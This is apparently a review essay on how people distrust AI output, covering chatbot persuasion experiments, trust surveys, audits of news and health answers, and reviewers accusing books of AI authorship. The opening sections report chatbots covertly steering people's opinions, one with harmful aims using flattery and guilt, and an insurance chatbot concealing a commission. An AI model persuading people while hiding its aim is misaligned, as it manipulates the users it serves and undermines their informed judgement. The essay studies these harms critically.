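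Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to one. That cannot explain the earlier result, because only 31% of the Americans who saw no label thought that AI had written their message. The label was therefore news to most people who saw it, and it still made no difference. A better explanation for both results may be that AI origin is not much of a reason to reject an argument. A relevant fact about tax policy is just as relevant when the reader knows that it came from a chatbot. But learning that somebody selected the facts to change her mind gives her a reason to wonder what they left out.

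Participants also rated their agreement that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them. The average across all three groups was only 2.80 on a seven-point scale. The AI label did not change this rating, but disclosing the chatbot's aim raised it by 0.62 points. These figures imply averages of roughly 2.6 without the disclosure and 3.2 with it. Participants whom the chatbot influenced covertly therefore felt less manipulated than those who had read its instructions, and even those who had read them mostly disagreed that it had tried to manipulate them.

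That disagreement may be reasonable. The chatbot relied on evidence, and once participants had read its instructions, they knew its aim. Its approach was then close to rational persuasion by the standard of Akbulut and colleagues. The ratings without the disclosure are more worrying, because the aim was concealed and few people seem to have noticed or minded.

Disclosure seems to have worked mostly by making people think more critically. People who knew the aim silently argued with the chatbot more (by 0.49 points out of 7) and felt slightly colder towards it (by 5 points out of 100). Anger stayed low in every group, at 1.7 to 1.9 out of 7, and did not reliably increase. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not ask specifically about unease. But their results look more like reasoned distrust than a bad feeling, and that distrust depended on information that people could not have learned from the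 chatbot's replies.

The reduction was smaller than the 78% that Smith and colleagues achieved. This may be because DISARM kept naming tactics throughout the conversation, or because its chatbot had harmful aims and relied more on flattery and guilt than on evidence. The experiments differ in so many ways that the gap is hard to interpret.

Whether being less persuaded protects people depends on what the chatbot is arguing for. The 60 policies had no right answers, so we cannot tell from the results whether people who knew the aim rejected weak arguments more than strong ones. They may have discounted all arguments equally. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments may want to use chatbots to inform people and build support, and that honestly stating their purpose would make these campaigns less effective too. Participants who knew the aim also judged the campaign's methods less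 acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

A disclosure also has to be true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr based theirs on the chatbot's actual instructions, but an insurance company that hides its commission is unlikely to disclose it on a card before the chat begins. The two researchers therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Neither experiment let people protect themselves in the most obvious way, by leaving after the first reply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and Smith and colleagues required at least seven messages. The man who closed the insurance chatbot's window after one reply stopped the sale because he felt uneasy, and he didn't need to know about the commission or name a tactic to do so. In the DISARM experiment, he would have had to keep talking.

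## Surveys, reviews and audits outside the laboratory

In the experiments, researchers usually knew which answers were wrong or which chatbots had a hidden aim. People who use AI at home or at work rarely know either. Surveys record how much these people distrust AI, and auditors separately test how often AI systems get things wrong. If everyday distrust tracks error, people should be warier of the answers, subjects and systems in which auditors find the most errors.

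### What makes people check an answer

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. The survey ran in May 2025, so it describes experiences with systems that are now out of date.

Before mentioning mistakes, Kelley and colleagues asked people how they felt about generative AI. Many called it exciting, useful or worrying, sometimes all at once. Their worries included lost jobs, laziness, fake videos, theft from artists and water use, most of which have nothing to do with whether a particular answer is right. Some people brought up accuracy unprompted, including one who found AI helpful but was "suspicious of the results".

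Only 11% rated AI results as very trustworthy, and trust was closely tied to general attitudes toward AI. The odds of high trust were about 21 times as high among people who found generative AI very useful as among those who did not find it useful, although the 95% interval runs from 8 to 54. The odds were about nine times as high among people who were very excited as among those who were not excited. This fits the affect heuristic, but people may also like AI because it has given them good answers.

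Respondents who were very familiar with generative AI had higher odds of trusting its results (2.3 times) and of saying that it often makes mistakes (2.6 times). Both answers can be reasonable, since someone who knows these tools well may have seen them invent references and still trust them for a first draft. Trust and perceived error rate are different things, so a survey that measures only one can't be used to infer the other.

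Kelley and colleagues then asked whether people checked AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. Many checked because they knew AI makes mistakes, because the task was important, or because an error would embarrass them. These reasons apply to every answer on a given task, right or wrong.

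Another 99 people, or 11%, said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. This is the survey's closest evidence of felt distrust alerting people to possible errors. The question was open-ended, so others may do the same but not have mentioned it.

Using suspicion this way makes false alarms much less harmful. If Reader A in the earlier example checks the 40 distrusted answers instead of discarding them, A finds 16 of the 20 errors and loses only some time on the 24 good answers. A would find about eight by checking 40 answers at random. But A still misses the four errors in answers that A didn't distrust, and Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only suspicious results may skip the errors that are hardest to notice.

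About a quarter of people said they compared AI results with other sources, often through a search engine. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the links, so this is a weaker check than it used to be. Others didn't check because they were using AI to save time, or because they had checked at first and come to trust it. Without checking, they no longer get the feedback that could show their trust was misplaced.

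People may overstate how much they check. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The two figures don't strictly conflict, since a person can check an answer without opening its links, but both are self-reported.

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight phrases they liked or disliked in notices about AI. People disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to verify the results. The researchers recommend avoiding vague, repeated warnings. However, a warning can work even if people dislike it. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which makes the kind of product that carries these warnings.

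### Trust in AI news and health information

Few people trust news from AI chatbots, but chatbot users trust it much more than non-users do. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) draws on surveys in dozens of countries by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Overall, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. About one person in ten gets news from a chatbot each week, so the overall figure for chatbots mostly reflects the views of people who don't.

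In Kelley and colleagues' survey, non-users trusted AI results least, but users and non-users gave broadly similar estimates of how often AI makes mistakes. Non-users' distrust therefore doesn't seem to come from a higher estimate of the error rate, and it cannot be a response to errors in answers they have never read. Users' higher trust does not show that the answers are good, because people misled by a chatbot may stop using it and become non-users.

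Some users seem to act on doubt. Chatbot users who click through to the original news source are more likely than search engine or social media users to say they do so to verify the news or learn about the source. Wanting more detail is still the most common reason (51%).

People often use chatbots for health information without trusting them. Cha, in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, describes an April 2026 report on a nationally representative West Health and Gallup survey of about 5,600 American adults. One in four used chatbots for health information. According to the president of the West Health Policy Center, a third used AI and trusted it, a third used it and did not trust it, and the rest were unsure. Cha also reports that 14% had skipped seeing a health provider because of what AI told them.

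The largest survey of patients is older and covers AI in medicine generally. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. About 58% had a positive view of AI in medicine and 10% a negative one. Trust fell only slightly as the stakes rose, with 48.5% trusting AI much or very much to provide health information and 41.8% trusting it that much to make vital decisions.

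Patients also had to choose between an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow and a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not, and 70 per cent chose the first. Many patients would therefore prefer a system that makes more errors, though they may have good reasons, such as wanting a doctor to be able to catch a mistake.

These patients picked up the questionnaire in hospital, often in a radiology department, so they were not a random sample. 72% said they had little or no knowledge of AI. Their answers are better evidence of what people hope and fear than of how they react to AI mistakes.

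*Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller, more recent survey of people with more reason to consult a chatbot. The 115 respondents were patients with rare diseases and parents of children who have them. About 62% were moderately to extremely concerned about accuracy, but only seven people reported harm. This doesn't show that the concern was excessive, because cautious people may have avoided harm by checking, and others may not have realised that an answer harmed them. Nearly half had never used generative AI in connection with the disease, and most respondents had a university degree.

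### Audits of news and health answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the largest audit of AI answers about news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. The 20% figure is more relevant to error because a true statement can have a bad source.

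This was the second round, after a BBC study in February 2025. The two rounds covered different broadcasters, but the EBU and BBC also compared results for the BBC alone, where the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). People whose distrust comes from headlines about those figures may be reacting to systems that no longer exist. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since AI assistants compete with them for an audience.

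More recent audits suggest that chatbot answers can be problematic without containing false statements. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get facts right but fail on context and judgement, subtly lending legitimacy to conspiracy theories. A reader who relies on noticing false claims would miss these failures.

In April 2026, Tiller and colleagues published an audit of chatbot health advice in BMJ Open. In February 2025 they had put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok), ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. One question was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. Two experts rated the 250 responses and judged 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for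 misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). A response counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance, according to Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026).

Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) describes the questions behind the 49.6% figure as "adversarial-like", meaning that the researchers wrote them to stress-test the chatbots. The figure is therefore not the error rate for ordinary health questions.

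Other auditors asked different questions and got very different results. In a study that Cha describes, 21 models suggested diagnoses for 29 written patient cases. They were wrong 80% of the time with only limited early information, but did well with more complete information. Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on patients' requests for medical advice, and *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises their results. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, both chatbots performed well overall on questions about breast cancer.

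| Questions | Answers with problems |
|---|---|
| News and current affairs | 45% had a significant issue, 20% a major accuracy error |
| Health topics prone to misinformation | 50% problematic, 20% highly problematic |
| Patients' requests for medical advice | 22% to 43% problematic, 5% to 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot |
| Diagnosis from limited early information | 80% wrong |

Nearly all these figures come from systems that developers have since replaced. The rosacea study tested somewhat newer systems and still found that ChatGPT-5.2 invented 18% to 50% of its references, depending on the question set.

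### Why distrust and error rates cannot be matched

The Reuters Institute found that 80% of people don't trust news from chatbots, and the EBU found that 45% of the answers have a significant issue. The gap between these figures doesn't show that people are too suspicious, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of answers.

Suppose everyone in a country knew that 20% of chatbot answers about news contained a major error. Someone who wants a rough idea of an election result might call that trustworthy, while a journalist who has to print the figures might not. A survey could find that 10% or 90% of the population distrusts chatbots, even though they all know the error rate. The 80% figure also includes people who are neutral or have no opinion.

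Comparing news with health can't show whether distrust tracks error or risk, because the surveys and audits in the two domains measured different things. About 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get, while only about a third of people who use AI for health trust it. Auditors found problems in 45% of news answers and 50% of health answers. Trust seems lower where AI is less reliable, but one survey covers dozens of countries and the other only the United States, and their questions differ. The journalists who audited the news answers looked for faulty sourcing, while the health experts looked for possible harm and used questions meant to draw out bad answers. With easier questions, the health experts could easily have found problems in a smaller share of answers than the journalists did.

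A fair comparison would survey the same people about several subjects in the same wording, and audit answers to typical questions on each subject by the same standard. Tiller and colleagues came closer to meeting the auditing requirement by applying one standard to five subjects. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Someone whose distrust matched these results would be more suspicious of a chatbot's advice on protein powder than on chemotherapy.

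People may well feel the opposite. In a survey by Busch and colleagues, 28% of patients would accept the use of AI only for minor illnesses such as a cold, while 34% would accept it even for severe ones such as cancer. Caution about severe illness can be sensible even if it doesn't track error, because a mistake about cancer usually does more harm than a mistake about a cold. The patients were thinking of AI in hospitals in 2023, not chatbots in 2025, so their answers cannot be checked against the audit.

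Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its news answers, while the other three assistants had them in around a third. The trust figures above also can't show whether people distrusted Gemini more, because they cover AI chatbots or AI in general. Even if people did, they might have been wrong to extend that distrust beyond news, because Tiller and colleagues found similar quality across all five chatbots, including Gemini.

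Gemini's problems were also mostly about sourcing, and readers usually have to open a source to discover that it does not support the answer. They may be less likely to check if the source is a familiar name. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. If so, people will trust an answer more when it wrongly credits a claim to a respected newspaper.

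In the health audit, the chatbots' tone did not help distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Tiller and colleagues report that the chatbots consistently sounded confident and refused to answer only two of the 250 questions.

### Accusing books of being AI-written

Book reviews show unprompted distrust. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. The books came from eight categories, three of them about AI. The language model GPT-5.2 scored each review for whether the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and flagged 38 (4.4%). Two of these did not mention AI authorship, which left 36 accusations.

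Books about generative AI drew the most suspicion, with 35% of their critical reviews flagged. The figure was below 6% in every other category, including gardening (5.7%) and American history (0.8%).

| Main evidence the reviewer gave | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| None | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible signs of AI, such as odd images | 4 |
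| An author who seemed not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Flagged reviews complained more about shallow content (d = 0.90) and poor presentation (d = 0.78) than other critical reviews did. They also complained more about factual errors, but only two reviewers based their accusations mainly on errors. One reviewer wrote that a guide to herbs had photographs of the wrong plants, an error that could harm readers who use the guide to choose plants to eat, whether a person or AI made the book.

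The link between suspicion and bad quality is hard to interpret because Dibia looked for accusations of AI use only in critical reviews. These reviews leave out readers who enjoyed an AI-written book and people who suspected AI from the cover and never bought the book. Dibia also used the reviews that Amazon ranks as most helpful, so the sample represents prominent criticism rather than readers in general.

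Nobody established who had written the books, so we cannot calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Some of the suspicion may have been well founded. Self-published books attracted more of it, which is what we would expect if more of them contain AI text. Reviewers of some books also independently pointed to the same kind of evidence, such as an author they could not trace.

A book's subject also seems to affect how readers explain its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books in the three AI categories also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books in categories that were neither technical nor about AI. Readers of AI books may have had AI on their minds, or those books may have contained more AI-generated text.

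Some cues were probably poor. Several reviewers took bad grammar or editing as a sign of AI, whereas Russell and colleagues' expert readers associated AI with nearly perfect grammar. All six accusations in the computer security category were against guides for certification exams, which are formulaic because they follow a published syllabus.

### The cost to human authors

At least two of the 36 accusations were false, because the books predate ChatGPT. One reviewer in 2024 called most of a 2018 book AI-generated, and another in 2025 wrote that a 2019 book read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT, though the second reviewer may have meant only a comparison. Others may be false too, but most of the books are too recent for their publication dates to rule out AI use.

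The true share could be much higher. If 20 of 100 books were written by AI, readers as accurate as the inexperienced ones in Russell and colleagues' study would accuse about 11 AI books and 42 human ones, so nearly four in five accusations would be false. Readers as accurate as the study's experts would accuse about 19 AI books and two human ones. Reviewers choose whether to accuse a book and may do so only when they feel sure, but the inexperienced readers felt almost as sure as the experts.

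A reader who wrongly distrusts a chatbot's answer loses a good answer, but when a reviewer wrongly accuses a human author of using AI, most of the harm falls on the author. The reviewer has little reason to be careful and will probably never learn of the mistake. Authors usually can't prove that they wrote every sentence, and those who write in a second language may be especially at risk. One reviewer of a security guide could not decide whether to blame AI, poor editing or an author whose first language was not English.

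Dibia found no sign that suspicion hurt sales. The accused books had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their categories, compared with 7.0 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the sample included only bestsellers, so it would have excluded any book that an accusation had kept from becoming one.

Automated detectors do not settle these disputes. According to an analysis described in *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026), one in five Kindle books in a large sample contained more than 25% AI-generated text, and AI had written 60% of a bestselling romance. De Vos notes that such detection is controversial, partly because of false positives.

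Combining many people's judgements might work better than relying on one person's. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit community where users guess whether images and videos are real. If each of 25 people is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. But people who rely on the same misleading cue tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers on Amazon can also read earlier accusations before writing their own. Ten reviews that call a book AI-written are much weaker evidence if nine of the reviewers got the idea from the first.
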